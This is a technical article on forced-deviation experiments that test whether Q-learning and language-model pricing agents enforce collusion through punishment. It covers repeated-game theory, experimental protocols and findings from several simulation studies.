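# Forced-deviation experiments: testing whether learning agents enforce cooperation or collusion by punishment

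## Why high prices do not by themselves show enforcement

A forced-deviation experiment tests why learning agents keep to some joint behaviour. The experimenter overrides one agent's action, for example by making a pricing program undercut the price it and its competitor have been charging, and records what the other agents do next. The overridden agent is the deviator, and the others are its rivals. If the rivals' reactions make the deviation unprofitable, those reactions sustain the joint behaviour, which is what enforcement means. If the rivals carry on as before, the agents must be cooperating or colluding for some other reason.

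Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price to learn why neither did so on its own. They could not have learned this from the prices alone, for reasons found in the theory of repeated games.

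### A market with two firms

Two firms sell similar products. In each period they set their prices at the same moment, customers buy, both firms see both prices, and the next period begins. Calvano and colleagues use logit demand, a standard formula in which a firm's sales fall smoothly as its price rises against its rival's. With prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

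and earns (p₁ − c) × q₁. Here a is the quality of the products, c the cost of a unit, and μ a measure of how different the products are: the larger μ is, the fewer customers switch when one firm is slightly cheaper. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The usual setting is a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25, and most later experiments reuse it.

Two prices serve as landmarks. At the one-shot Nash price, each firm's price is the most profitable reply to the other's, so neither would change it if the game lasted a single period. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both firms would choose. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, put the first at 1.473 and the second at 1.925. Economists call any price above the Nash price supracompetitive, whatever its cause. (The Nash price is itself well above cost, because the products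 differ and each firm has some customers who prefer it.)

Suppose both firms charge 1.925. A firm's static best response, the price that maximises its profit in the current period, satisfies (p − c)(1 − q) = μ. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses this condition for its benchmarks. With the rival at 1.925, the best response is about 1.66. If the firm cuts its price to that level, its margin falls, but its sales rise from 0.36 to 0.62 and its profit rises by more than a fifth.

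| Prices of firm 1 and firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473 and 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 1.66 and 1.925 (firm 1 undercuts) | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The undercut leaves the rival with less profit than it would earn at the Nash price. Each firm can calculate this, so neither has a reason to charge 1.925 in a one-period game.

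### Making the undercut unprofitable

When firms compete repeatedly, a firm deciding whether to undercut its rival today must also consider the rival's price tomorrow. It weights future profits by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a profit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much as the same profit now.

The simplest threat is grim trigger, the rule that game theorists associate with Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. A firm charges the high price as long as everybody has done so, and after any undercut it charges the Nash price for ever. Write M for the monopoly profit, N for the Nash profit and D for the profit from the best undercut. Staying at the monopoly price is worth M/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The threat deters the undercut if

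M/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N).

In the logit duopoly the right-hand side is 0.074/0.189, or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues, who give the threshold as about 40 per cent, set δ at 0.95, well above the level collusion requires. At that value the firms do not need a permanent punishment, because one period at the Nash price costs the deviator 0.95 × 0.115 = 0.109, more than the 0.074 it gained. An experimenter should therefore not expect an effective punishment to be long or especially harsh.

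Abreu's *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames* (1986) describes a different threat. After a deviation, all firms charge a very low price (the stick) and then return together to the high one (the carrot). The low price may be below the Nash price, so punishing can hurt the punisher too, but a firm that shirks the punishment restarts it. The course text from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that firms accept the pain for fear of prolonging it and delaying the reward. In the logit duopoly, suppose the stick is one period in which both firms sell at cost and earn nothing. Undercutting is then unprofitable once δ × 0.338 exceeds 0.074, which happens when δ is above about 0.22, and at that point shirking the punishment is unprofitable too. Firms too impatient for grim trigger could still hold the monopoly price this way. Calvano and colleagues' agents could not punish this harshly, because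 the lowest price available to them is 1.43.

Under tit-for-tat, a firm charges whatever its rival charged in the previous period. If a firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period, its rival charges 1.66 in the next, and the firm then earns 0.201 instead of 0.338. At δ = 0.95, that loss has a present value of 0.130 at the time of the cut, which makes the cut unprofitable. If both firms follow the rule, the low price alternates between them indefinitely, and nothing returns both of them to 1.925. The rules differ in forgiveness, the return to the earlier cooperative behaviour after a punishment. Stick-and-carrot includes forgiveness, grim trigger has none, and two tit-for-tat players need some outside accident to end the alternation.

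### What counts as collusion

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as firms using strategies that contain a reward–punishment scheme, in which a firm is rewarded for abiding by the supracompetitive outcome and punished for departing from it. The scheme produces high prices, but high prices can also arise without it. His example is a group of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. Regulation then keeps prices above the competitive level, and no firm needs to fear punishment by its rivals.

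He compares collusion to a self-enforcing contract. No court will enforce it, so the penalty for cheating must be large enough to outweigh the gain and must also be credible, meaning that the firms that have to impose it would find it in their interest to do so. Tran and Yu keep the first requirement but relax the second. They count a response as enforcement if it makes the deviation unprofitable and is more aggressive than a non-punishing rival's would be, so an agent that mechanically copies its rival's last price can qualify.

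Either way, the definition concerns what agents *would* do if one undercut the other. When a collusive arrangement works, nobody undercuts, so nobody punishes, and the record contains two steady prices. Situations that agents reach in normal play are called on path, and those reached only after a disturbance are called off path. The reward–punishment scheme is almost entirely off path.

Den Boer and colleagues analyse a reduced version of the market in which firms can charge only the Nash price or the monopoly price, and agents remember one period. A strategy sets a price for each of the four possible combinations of the two firms' previous prices, so there are 16 strategies. Eight of them charge the monopoly price if both firms charged it in the previous period. If any two of these eight start at the monopoly price, both firms keep charging it forever, so every pairing produces the same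 price record. The eight include grim trigger, but also the strategy of always charging the monopoly price, against which undercutting is profitable every time.

When human managers set prices, an outsider has little hope of learning the other three answers. Harrington notes in an earlier version of his article that software is different, because the strategy is written down in the algorithm. This is literally true for simple agents. At any moment of a simulation, Calvano and colleagues know what each agent would do in every possible situation. But the strategy is hard to interpret, because each agent in their market assigns a price to 225 situations, the assignments vary from run to run, and averaging over runs blurs the pattern. Forcing a deviation picks out the relevant assignments, which are the ones the agents would use after an actual undercut.

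### One index, several causes

Studies of pricing agents usually report their outcomes on a scale between the two landmarks. The price index is

(average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price),

and the profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues write as Δ, is the same fraction with profits in place of prices. On both scales 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. They can still disagree in between. If both firms charge 1.81, the price index is 0.75 but the profit gain is 0.92, because joint profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. The zero point needs some care as well. Agents that choose from a list of prices may not have the exact Nash price available, and in Calvano and colleagues' market two agents that settle on the listed price just above it already show a profit gain of about 12 per cent.

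More seriously, neither the profit gain nor the price index shows which strategies firms use. As den Boer and colleagues point out, two firms that always charge the monopoly price have a profit gain of 1 even if neither would punish the other for deviating. Similarly, an agent that charges twice its cost, whatever its rival does, has a price index of 1.17 in the standard market, only because twice the cost happens to be near the monopoly price there.

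Agents that have learned nothing can still score as half-collusive. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that if both firms draw their prices at random from the list that Calvano and colleagues' agents use, the average price is 1.699 and the average profit is 0.280, which puts both the price index and the profit gain at about 0.5. The list runs from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, so random prices average about halfway between the two. On a list centred on the Nash price, the same random agents would earn 0.172 and show a profit gain of about −0.44. Trained agents do not choose at random, but learning can also go wrong in ways that leave prices high. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning agents restricted their output most when they had no memory and no regard for the future, conditions under which no threat could have worked.

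Tran and Yu produced two of these causes in one study. They trained small language models against different scripted rivals, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a tit-for-tat player and models trained against a habitual undercutter reached nearly identical price indices (1.17 and 1.16) and profits. When one copy cuts its price by 10 per cent, models trained against the tit-for-tat player do not react, and the cut is profitable. Those trained against the undercutter match the cut, and it loses money in four of nine training runs. Four in nine is a modest count from a few small models, but one pair of each kind is enough to show that the price index cannot distinguish pairs that respond to a price cut from pairs that do not.

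### How a Q-learning agent arrives at its prices

The agents in most of this work are tabular Q-learners. Such an agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the state is the pair of prices from the last period. There are 15 possible prices, so the table has 225 states and 15 actions, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit the agent will earn if it charges that price in that state and chooses well from then on. The agent's policy is to charge the price with the highest estimate in the current state.

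After each period the agent corrects one cell, the one for the state s it was in and the price p it chose:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces; 0.15 is the representative value. The formula has no term for a rival or for punishment. The rival affects the update only through the agent's profit and the next state, which is a pair of prices that includes the rival's. An agent that remembers only one period can still carry out a punishment lasting several periods, because each step of a price war creates a new pair of prices, which is a state with its own row in the table.

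To fill the table, the agent must try prices that look bad. In period t it ignores its estimates and picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), which starts at 100 per cent. With the representative β of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the probability is still 37 per cent after 250,000 periods and falls below 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues treat learning as complete when both agents' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all of their runs met this test, typically after several hundred thousand periods or more. No theorem guarantees that runs will meet it, or that the resulting policies are good replies to each other. The guarantees for Q-learning assume a fixed environment, and here the environment includes another agent that is also learning.

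The table's estimates are least reliable in the off-path cells. At the representative settings, random exploration visits each cell about 20 times on average, and most of those visits come early. For a state that arises only when both agents have just picked at random, half of the expected exploratory visits fall within the first 58,000 periods or so, when each agent is still choosing at random about 80 per cent of the time. The agent therefore mostly learns how to respond to random choices there. den Boer and colleagues find in their two-price version, with δ = 0.95, that grim trigger is not an equilibrium until the exploration probability has dropped below about 0.52, so an agent cannot learn from early experience that a threat of this kind is worth carrying out. Once exploration has faded, the agents stop visiting these states and the estimates stop changing, so the convergence test does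 not detect the problem.

Agents get more experience of states one step off the path than of states further away, because a single random price by one agent is enough to reach them. An agent's first reply to a forced undercut is therefore probably based on more experience than its later moves, if those moves lead to rarer combinations of prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the errors by working out the best reply to each rival's final policy. In about half of the representative runs, both agents played best replies on path, and the average loss from on-path choices was 0.2 per cent of discounted profit. Over all states, the average loss was 1.8 per cent, and the policies were very rarely best replies in every state. That 1.8 per cent is more than the whole gain from the best undercut of the monopoly price, which is about 1.1 per cent of discounted profit. The gain is this small because,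 at δ = 0.95, a single period accounts for only 5 per cent of a steady stream of profits.

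## How an experimenter forces a deviation

An experimenter forces a deviation in a simulated market by replacing the price that one agent's policy selects with a different price in a chosen period. This takes one line of code. The rest of the experiment tests whether the override caused any later fall in a rival's price, which might have fallen anyway. Most versions follow the same steps.

1. Run the agents until their behaviour is stable.
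2. Save the state of the whole system, including the agents' policies, the past prices they can see and anything else they remember.
3. Switch learning and exploration off, or decide to leave them on.
4. Choose the deviator.
5. For one or more periods, replace the deviator's price with a price of the experimenter's choosing, while the rivals keep setting their own.
6. Release the deviator, so that its policy chooses its prices again.
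7. Record every agent's price and profit, from a few periods before the override until play has had time to settle again.
8. Compare this record with the path that the same system follows without the override. The comparison gives the impulse response.

In Calvano and colleagues' numbering, the agents charge their settled prices in period 0, and the experimenter forces one of them to cut its price in period 1. Because the agents set prices at the same time, the rival cannot react before period 2. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeat the experiment on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents and record prices from five periods before the cut to 40 periods after it.

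### Settled play and frozen policies

If prices are still drifting downwards when the experimenter forces a price cut, the drift can be mistaken for punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore wait until the agents pass a convergence test, which requires 100,000 periods without change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead train every pair of agents for a fixed two million periods. To check that this shortcut does not account for their results, they also train five pairs under the stricter rule.

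Pairs of agents that settle at different prices have different incentives to deviate, which makes their responses hard to compare. Experimenters therefore sometimes impose a common starting point. Tran and Yu override both firms for eight periods, holding their prices at twice their cost, before cutting one firm's price. But the imposed history can change whether a cut is profitable. For one of their pairs, a 10 per cent cut loses money in the pair's own settled play but makes money after the hold.

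Step 3 freezes the policies so that the agents' responses depend only on what they had learned before the deviation. A Q-learner that kept learning would update its table after the price cut, so its later prices would also reflect what it learned from the deviation. Freezing also stops exploration, so a random price can't be mistaken for a response. However, the experimenter can't observe how the agents would adapt if the market ran on for thousands of periods.

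A frozen pair of Q-learners with one period of memory is fully predictable, because the two prices from the last period determine the next two. The experimenter can calculate the undisturbed path exactly, and repeating a deviation from the same state adds no information. Language models are harder to freeze. Even after training has stopped, a model's prompt contains recent prices (the last 30 periods in Tran and Yu's main set-up), so the model can keep adapting to a price cut for as long as the cut remains in the prompt.

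### The size of the cut

Suppose both firms in the standard market charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and each earns 0.338 per period. If one firm then cuts its price, profits in that period depend on the size of the cut as follows:

| Forced price | Deviator's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (2% cut) | 0.356 | 0.318 |
| 1.73 (10% cut) | 0.406 | 0.237 |
| 1.66 (static best response) | 0.412 | 0.201 |
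| 1.473 (Nash price) | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Calvano and colleagues' main test uses the static best response, which brings the largest immediate gain. The cut it requires shrinks to zero as the starting price approaches the Nash price, and a rival can hardly respond to a tiny cut. Tran and Yu therefore also use a 10 per cent cut, which is visible from any starting price. From a price of 1.81, the two cuts are nearly the same, because the best response is about 1.62 and a 10 per cent cut leads to 1.63. From a price of twice the cost, the best response is a cut of about 16 per cent.

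Forcing the deviator down to the Nash price gives a clearer signal but less temptation to deviate. In the table, the deviator gains 0.030 from this cut, compared with 0.074 from the best response. If such a cut turns out to lose money, a smaller one could still be profitable.

With tabular agents, the experimenter can test every possible deviation. When two agents hold constant prices on a 15-price list, each has only 14 possible one-period changes, and Calvano and colleagues test all the cuts among them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also force price rises, to find out whether the rival reacts to undercutting in particular or to any disturbance. With language models, every test requires model calls and there are too many possible prices to test them all, so Tran and Yu try cuts of 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Against several of their pairs, a 5 per cent cut raises the deviating agent's profit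 but a 20 per cent cut lowers it, so the choice of cut can reverse the conclusion.

### Who deviates, and for how long

Two agents with identical designs can end up with different policies. In 37 per cent of Calvano and colleagues' representative sessions, the firms settled at constant but unequal prices. When prices differ, the firms have different incentives to deviate and may respond differently to a deviation, so a full test makes each firm deviate in turn.

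The usual deviation lasts one period. A rival that punishes only repeated low prices would look harmless in this test. A one-period cut also cannot show whether the length of a punishment depends on the length of the deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hand-coded a policy that charges the Nash price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold. When a scripted rival undercuts it for five periods, the policy punishes for exactly five periods and then returns to the high price. After a one-period cut, it would punish for one period, just like a policy that always punishes for one period.

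Calvano and colleagues also tried five-period price cuts and found price paths similar to those after one-period cuts. An override can also be permanent, which turns the deviator into a scripted opponent. That design shows whether the rival ever stops punishing a firm that keeps its price low, but not whether it would forgive a firm that raised its price again.

### After the release

In Calvano and colleagues' protocol, the deviator follows its own policy again from period 2. It may not return to its old price immediately, because the cut has created a new pair of last-period prices, and its policy may set another low price for that state. The rival's period-2 price is therefore its only response to the forced cut alone. From period 3 onwards, the rival is also reacting to prices the deviator chose itself.

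An experimenter who wants to isolate the rival's response can instead script the deviator's return to the old price. To find the most a deviator could earn, the experimenter has to calculate the deviator's best sequence of prices against the rival's frozen policy, which may include several price cuts.

Price cycles complicate the comparison in step 8. In Calvano and colleagues' representative sessions, 64 per cent of pairs settled at constant prices, 24 per cent alternated between two states, and 12 per cent went through longer cycles. For a cycling pair, the response may depend on when in the cycle the deviation occurs. The researchers therefore force a deviation from every point of the cycle, average the resulting paths, and count the average as one observation.

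A pair can also return to its old price cycle out of step. Suppose both firms alternate between 1.74 and 1.82, and after a deviation they resume this pattern one period late. The disturbed market is then at 1.82 whenever the undisturbed one is at 1.74, and vice versa, so their prices never match even though the old behaviour has fully returned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoid this problem by counting a pair as returned if it is back on the same cycle. They require identical prices only for pairs that had settled at constant prices.

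### The paired deviation test

The effect of a forced deviation is harder to measure when agents choose at random. A language model usually samples its answers, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge even without a deviation. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the rival's response to the deviation from its ordinary variation.

Tran and Yu's paired deviation test runs two copies of the market from the same saved state. The copies share the price history, the agents' notes to themselves, and all future random draws. In one copy, the experimenter overrides the deviator's price for one period, but the deviator still writes its usual note. Both copies then continue, for eight more periods in most tests. The random seed for each model call depends only on the session, the agent and the period, so the two copies should produce the same answers until the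 deviation changes what the agents see.

The measured response is the rival's price difference between the copies, divided by the size of the cut:

response = (rival's price in the undisturbed copy − rival's price in the disturbed copy) / (deviator's price without the cut − its forced price).

In Tran and Yu's example, both firms charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63, so the cut is 0.18. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the disturbed copy and 1.81 in the other, its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, a full match. Other prices would give other values:

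| Rival's next price, undisturbed | Rival's next price, disturbed | Response per unit of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 1.81 | 1.74 | 0.4 |
| 1.81 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 1.81 | 1.47 | 1.9 |
| 1.63 | 1.63 | 0 |

In the last row, the rival lowers its price by 0.18 right after the cut, but it would have done the same without the cut, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly show a full match. Dividing the response by the size of the cut also puts tests with different cuts on one scale, although a rival that answers every undercut with the same low price will still show a larger response per unit when the cut is small.

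Using the same random draws in both copies, a technique called common random numbers, makes the comparison more precise. If the rival's price has standard deviation σ in each copy and correlation r between them, the difference between the two prices has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41σ with unrelated draws and 0.32σ with a correlation of 0.95. The benefit fades once the agents in the two copies are reading different histories, because the same seed may then produce different answers for reasons unrelated to strategy.

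Tran and Yu checked how well the pairing works by running both copies without a deviation, which they call an A/A test. They used a second market, in which agents who know an asset's value place buy and sell orders. When the model ran on local servers, the rival's orders were identical in the two copies in 94–98 per cent of calls. Through OpenAI's commercial interface, which does not guarantee the same answer when a seed is repeated, they were identical in only 23–45 per cent.

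The mismatches added noise but no detectable bias. The rival's average response to the non-existent deviation, measured as how much more aggressively it traded, was 0.000 on the local servers and −0.024 ± 0.047 through the interface. Agents instructed to punish scored 0.34 on the same scale. An experimenter can therefore still detect a strong punisher through the interface, but needs more tests to detect a weak one.

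### Placebos and positive controls

A placebo is an agent that cannot enforce anything. If it produces the same result as the agents under test, the result is not evidence of enforcement. Calvano and colleagues ran agents without memory, which cannot respond to a past price cut, and agents with lower discount factors (δ), down to 0, at which future punishment is irrelevant. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly above what the price list alone produces. As δ fell to 0.35, the gain dropped from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent.

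It then rose a little as δ fell further, which no theory of punishment predicts. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn. In a steady state, new information has a relative weight of α(1 − δ), which is 0.0075 at the representative settings and 0.15 when δ is 0. The short-sighted agent therefore gives new information 20 times as much weight as the far-sighted agent does, which could explain any difference between them.

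A memoryless agent is also a poor placebo for the rival's *response*, because its response is zero by construction. A short-sighted agent with a memory is better, since it can react to a cut but has no reason to give up profit now to deter a later one. Tran and Yu use such agents, along with lone traders and prompts that mention another trader when none exists. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fill Q-tables with random numbers and put 1,024 pairs of these untrained agents through the same deviation test. Any pattern that the random pairs also show could come from the structure of the state space rather than from learning.

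Positive controls check that the test can detect punishment when it is present. Tran and Yu instructed a small language model to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with one period at the Nash price. In the standard market, if a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, such an agent should drop its own from 1.925 to 1.473, a response of about 1.7 per unit of the rival's cut. The measured response was 1.72.

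The policies that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote by hand also show that the agents under test could represent a punishment strategy. One of them is a grim trigger that fits in the same table of 225 states. Its own last price records whether a punishment is under way, because once the policy charges the Nash price, it never charges any other. A Q-learner's one-period memory therefore cannot explain its failure to punish.

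One of Tran and Yu's positive controls failed. In the asset market, some agents could see only the total of all orders, including random orders from uninformed traders, and were instructed to punish whenever that total was suspiciously large. The random orders set off so many punishments that the agents traded well above the agreed level even when nobody had deviated. Their response to a real forced deviation was 0.06 ± 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, so a similar result from uninstructed agents under these conditions is very weak evidence that they do not punish. When agents could see each other's orders, instructed punishers responded by 0.34 and the typical test could detect a response of 0.06, so a null result there is much more informative.

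### From a price path to a verdict

Researchers differ in what they count as punishment. Calvano and colleagues report how far the rival's price falls in period 2 and how often deviating lowers the deviator's discounted profit. Tran and Yu apply their two-part definition of enforcement. The rival's price cut has to be larger than the one that would maximise its current profit, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit the deviator cuts.

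Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) use a much simpler rule in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents are deep Q-networks, which replace the table of a Q-learner with a neural network, and costs in their market can change with inflation. At step 350,000 of a 400,000-step run, the researchers force one agent to charge the Nash price. They count the run as showing punishment if the other agent lowers its price at any point in the next five steps. Two of 50 runs met this condition.

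This rule is weak because many agents that punish nobody would satisfy it:

- A rival that only maximises its current profit lowers its price after a cut, because its best price has fallen.
- A rival whose own price alternates between two values lowers it every second period, with or without a deviation.
- If a rival's price falls in one period out of ten for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one fall in five periods is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

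The rule also gives a tiny one-period reduction the same score as a long price war, and it does not account for whether the deviator lost money. Comparison with an undisturbed copy would remove the second and third problems, and a best-response baseline would deal with the first.

In this study, however, the rule's leniency makes the negative result more convincing, because even a test that counts almost any price fall found only two positive runs out of 50. Those two may or may not be punishment, but in the other 48 the rival did not cut its price in the five steps after the deviation. The price list leaves some doubt. Tinoco and colleagues let agents choose among 15 markups between −50 and 200 per cent of cost, so neighbouring prices are about 18 per cent of cost apart, and a rival could not have followed with a cut of only a few per cent.

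### Averages and independent runs

An average over many pairs can show a path that none of them follows. Suppose every rival drops its price from 1.78 to 1.51 after a cut and later returns to 1.78 in a single jump, a third of them after two periods, a third after four and a third after six. The average price rises from 1.51 to 1.60, 1.69 and finally 1.78, which looks like a gradual return to cooperation. Similarly, if half the rivals punish harshly and half do nothing, the average looks like mild punishment by everyone.

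Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection to their average price path. For the sessions that settled at constant prices, they also report the 25th and 75th percentiles and the full range of prices in each period. Responses vary considerably in the first periods after the cut, but the fall and the recovery appear across the distribution. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give an example where the average is misleading. When they pair agents from different training runs, some trajectories stay at the lowest available price and the others are spread over a band above it. The mean lies between the two groups and describes neither, so they calculate their measures for each pair and then count pairs.

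Testing one trained pair 100 times gives a precise estimate for that pair but only one independent observation of the training method, so it can't show whether another training run would produce a similar pair. Tran and Yu's nine training runs against the habitual undercutter differed only in the random seed. When they paired the first trained model with itself, a 10 per cent cut lost 0.18 ± 0.03 of a period's Nash profit. For the fifth, the same cut gained 0.35 ± 0.11. Both intervals are narrow because they cover only repeated tests of one model, and a reader who saw only one of these runs would draw the wrong conclusion about the training method.

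The training run is therefore the unit of replication for a claim about what a training method produces. Four of the nine pairs enforced a high price, meaning that they kept prices well above the Nash level, matched the cut and made it unprofitable. In two others the cut also lost money, but the average price was already below the Nash price, so there was no high price to enforce. With only nine runs, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of pairs that enforce a high price is 14 to 79 per cent. Tabular agents have a large advantage here because they take little compute to train. Calvano and colleagues used 1,000 sessions and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used 1,024 pairs, which allows far more precise estimates. A language model with no special training for the market has no training run to repeat, so the session is the unit of replication instead. Deviations within one session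 share a history and are not independent. Tran and Yu calculate that treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of up to 2.2.

Running many tests also creates a risk of false positives. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on language-model traders that had not been instructed to punish, and two showed a significant response. Chance alone would produce about three, but either result would have looked like a discovery if reported alone.

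### Access to the agents

All of this requires a system that the experimenter can copy, interrupt and restart, which is rarely possible with companies' pricing programs in real markets. Tran and Yu suggest instead either running the deployed agent in a sandbox, which is a replica of its market, or forcing deviations in some real markets and comparing them with similar markets left alone. The second method gives wider intervals. A sandbox helps only if its other firms, customers and price history resemble the real ones closely enough for the agent to behave as it does in the real market.

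In a proposal for competition law, Harrington suggests a test that requires only the pricing program. An authority could feed it simulated data and observe the prices it returns. A forced deviation changes one firm's action, which its rival then observes through the market, whereas Harrington's test enters the change directly into the program's input. Both methods produce the same first response from a frozen Q-learner with one period of memory. Entering 1.63 and 1.81 as last period's prices is equivalent to forcing the program's competitor down to 1.63, and 225 such inputs would reveal the program's whole strategy.

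The equivalence weakens as programs become more complicated. With two periods of memory, the same price list produces 50,625 possible histories, so the tester has to know which prices the firms normally charge and concentrate on small departures from them. A language model may also rely on notes it wrote in earlier periods. A tester who invents a price history must then invent matching notes, whereas the paired test keeps the agent's real ones. One program's replies are enough to show whether it answers a cut with a lower price, but to learn whether the cut would have been profitable, the tester also needs the demand for both products and the competitor's program, or a good model of each.

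## How Q-learning pricing agents punish and forgive

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents at their representative settings, and the pairs ended with an average profit gain of 0.85. Only 28 per cent of the pairs settled with both firms charging the same constant price. The most common long-run price was 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925.

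### The reply to a price cut

Suppose two firms have settled on a long-run price of 1.78, and in period 1 the experimenter makes one of them charge its static best response, about 1.6. The rival still charges 1.78 in that period, but in period 2 it lowers its price by 13 per cent on average, to about 1.54. The deviator is now free to set its own price, and it charges about 1.56 instead of returning to 1.78. Both prices then climb, and in most cases they are back at their old levels after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost the deviator money in more than 95 per cent of cases.

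The deviator's low price in period 2 is surprising because its rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues infer that the deviator anticipates the punishment. Each agent has learned that a low price is most profitable after last-period prices of about 1.6 and 1.78, given how the other agent responds to those prices.

They repeated the test with every possible price cut, and the rival's reply hardly changed. The prices below are calculated from the average percentage changes they report for a long-run price of 1.78, and are accurate to about a cent.

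| Forced price in period 1 | Rival's price in period 2 | Deviator's price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 |

After a cut to 1.43, the deviator raises its price, and after a cut to 1.74, it lowers its price much further, so the two firms end up at nearly the same prices in both cases. Tran and Yu's scale divides the rival's response by the size of the cut, so the same response would score about 0.7 for the deepest cut in the table and about 6 for the shallowest.

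The rival's reply depends much more on the price at which the pair started. The rival cuts its price by 8 or 9 per cent from a long-run price of 1.66, and by about 18 per cent from 1.93. Both cuts bring its price to between 1.5 and 1.6. The agents seem to move to a low price range after any disturbance, rather than cut the old price by a fixed percentage.

For small cuts, this produces what Calvano and colleagues call overshooting. When the experimenter lowers one price from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms' prices are near 1.55 a period later, a much larger drop than the experimenter imposed. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would not first move further away from it, whereas a punishment has to push prices further down. This is the researchers' best argument from the shape of the path alone. It rules out simple drift, but a policy table can move prices in any direction from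 any state, whether or not the move serves a purpose, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that deterrence explains the fall.

In the five-period version of the test, Calvano and colleagues held the deviator at the listed price nearest to the Nash price. Prices recovered once the deviator could set its own price again.

Rivals also cut their prices after a deviation throughout the range of learning parameters that Calvano and colleagues tested, which covered 10,000 combinations of the learning rate α and the exploration parameter β. Combinations with deeper first cuts had higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76, and the researchers read this as a further sign of genuine collusion. The correlation may be partly arithmetic, however. If the punishment price is always between 1.5 and 1.6, pairs with higher long-run prices have further to fall, so their percentage cuts will be larger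 whether or not the threat of a cut keeps their prices up.

### Comparison with the textbook strategies

The strategies from the theory of repeated games make different predictions for the same forced cuts. Suppose again that both firms charge 1.78.

| Strategy | Rival's reply to 1.74 | Rival's reply to 1.43 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.47 | 1.47 | Both stay at 1.47 |
| Stick-and-carrot | 1.43 | 1.43 | Both return to 1.78 at once |
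| Tit-for-tat | 1.74 | 1.43 | The low price alternates between the firms |
| Q-learning agents, on average | 1.54 | 1.54 | Both climb back over several periods |

Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. Tit-for-tat also fits badly, because the agents do not match the size of the price cut. Stick-and-carrot is the closest match, but the agents punish less harshly than they could, since their punishment price of 1.54 is still above the Nash price, and prices recover gradually on average.

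The agents generally punished mildly even when their price list allowed harsher punishments. In a variant, Calvano and colleagues extended the bottom of the list from 1.43 to 0.99, just below cost. The rival's first price cut then averaged 11 per cent, which still left its price far above cost. Long-run prices were lower with the extended list, and the profit gain fell to 0.61.

### Why the agents return to high prices

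Calvano and colleagues attribute forgiveness to the agents' exploration during training. Each agent repeatedly charges random prices as it explores, and the other agent can't tell a random low price from a deliberate undercut. A pair that never forgave would therefore spend most of its training at low prices.

By a rough calculation, grim trigger would do badly. Suppose two agents charge the high price only if both charged it in the previous period, and otherwise charge the Nash price. After a million periods at the representative settings, each agent still picks a random price with a probability of 1.8 per cent, so a random price breaks up cooperation about once every 30 periods. Cooperation resumes only when both agents happen to pick the high price in the same period, which would occur about once in 670,000 periods. Agents that return to the high price by themselves lose only a few periods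 of cooperation each time a random price disrupts it.

This does not guarantee that the agents will learn to forgive. Calvano and colleagues concede that a pair might begin to cooperate only after exploration has died out, when accidents would no longer matter. They therefore checked when their agents began to earn more than agents that explore at the same rate but otherwise charge the Nash price. This happened early in training, while exploration was still frequent.

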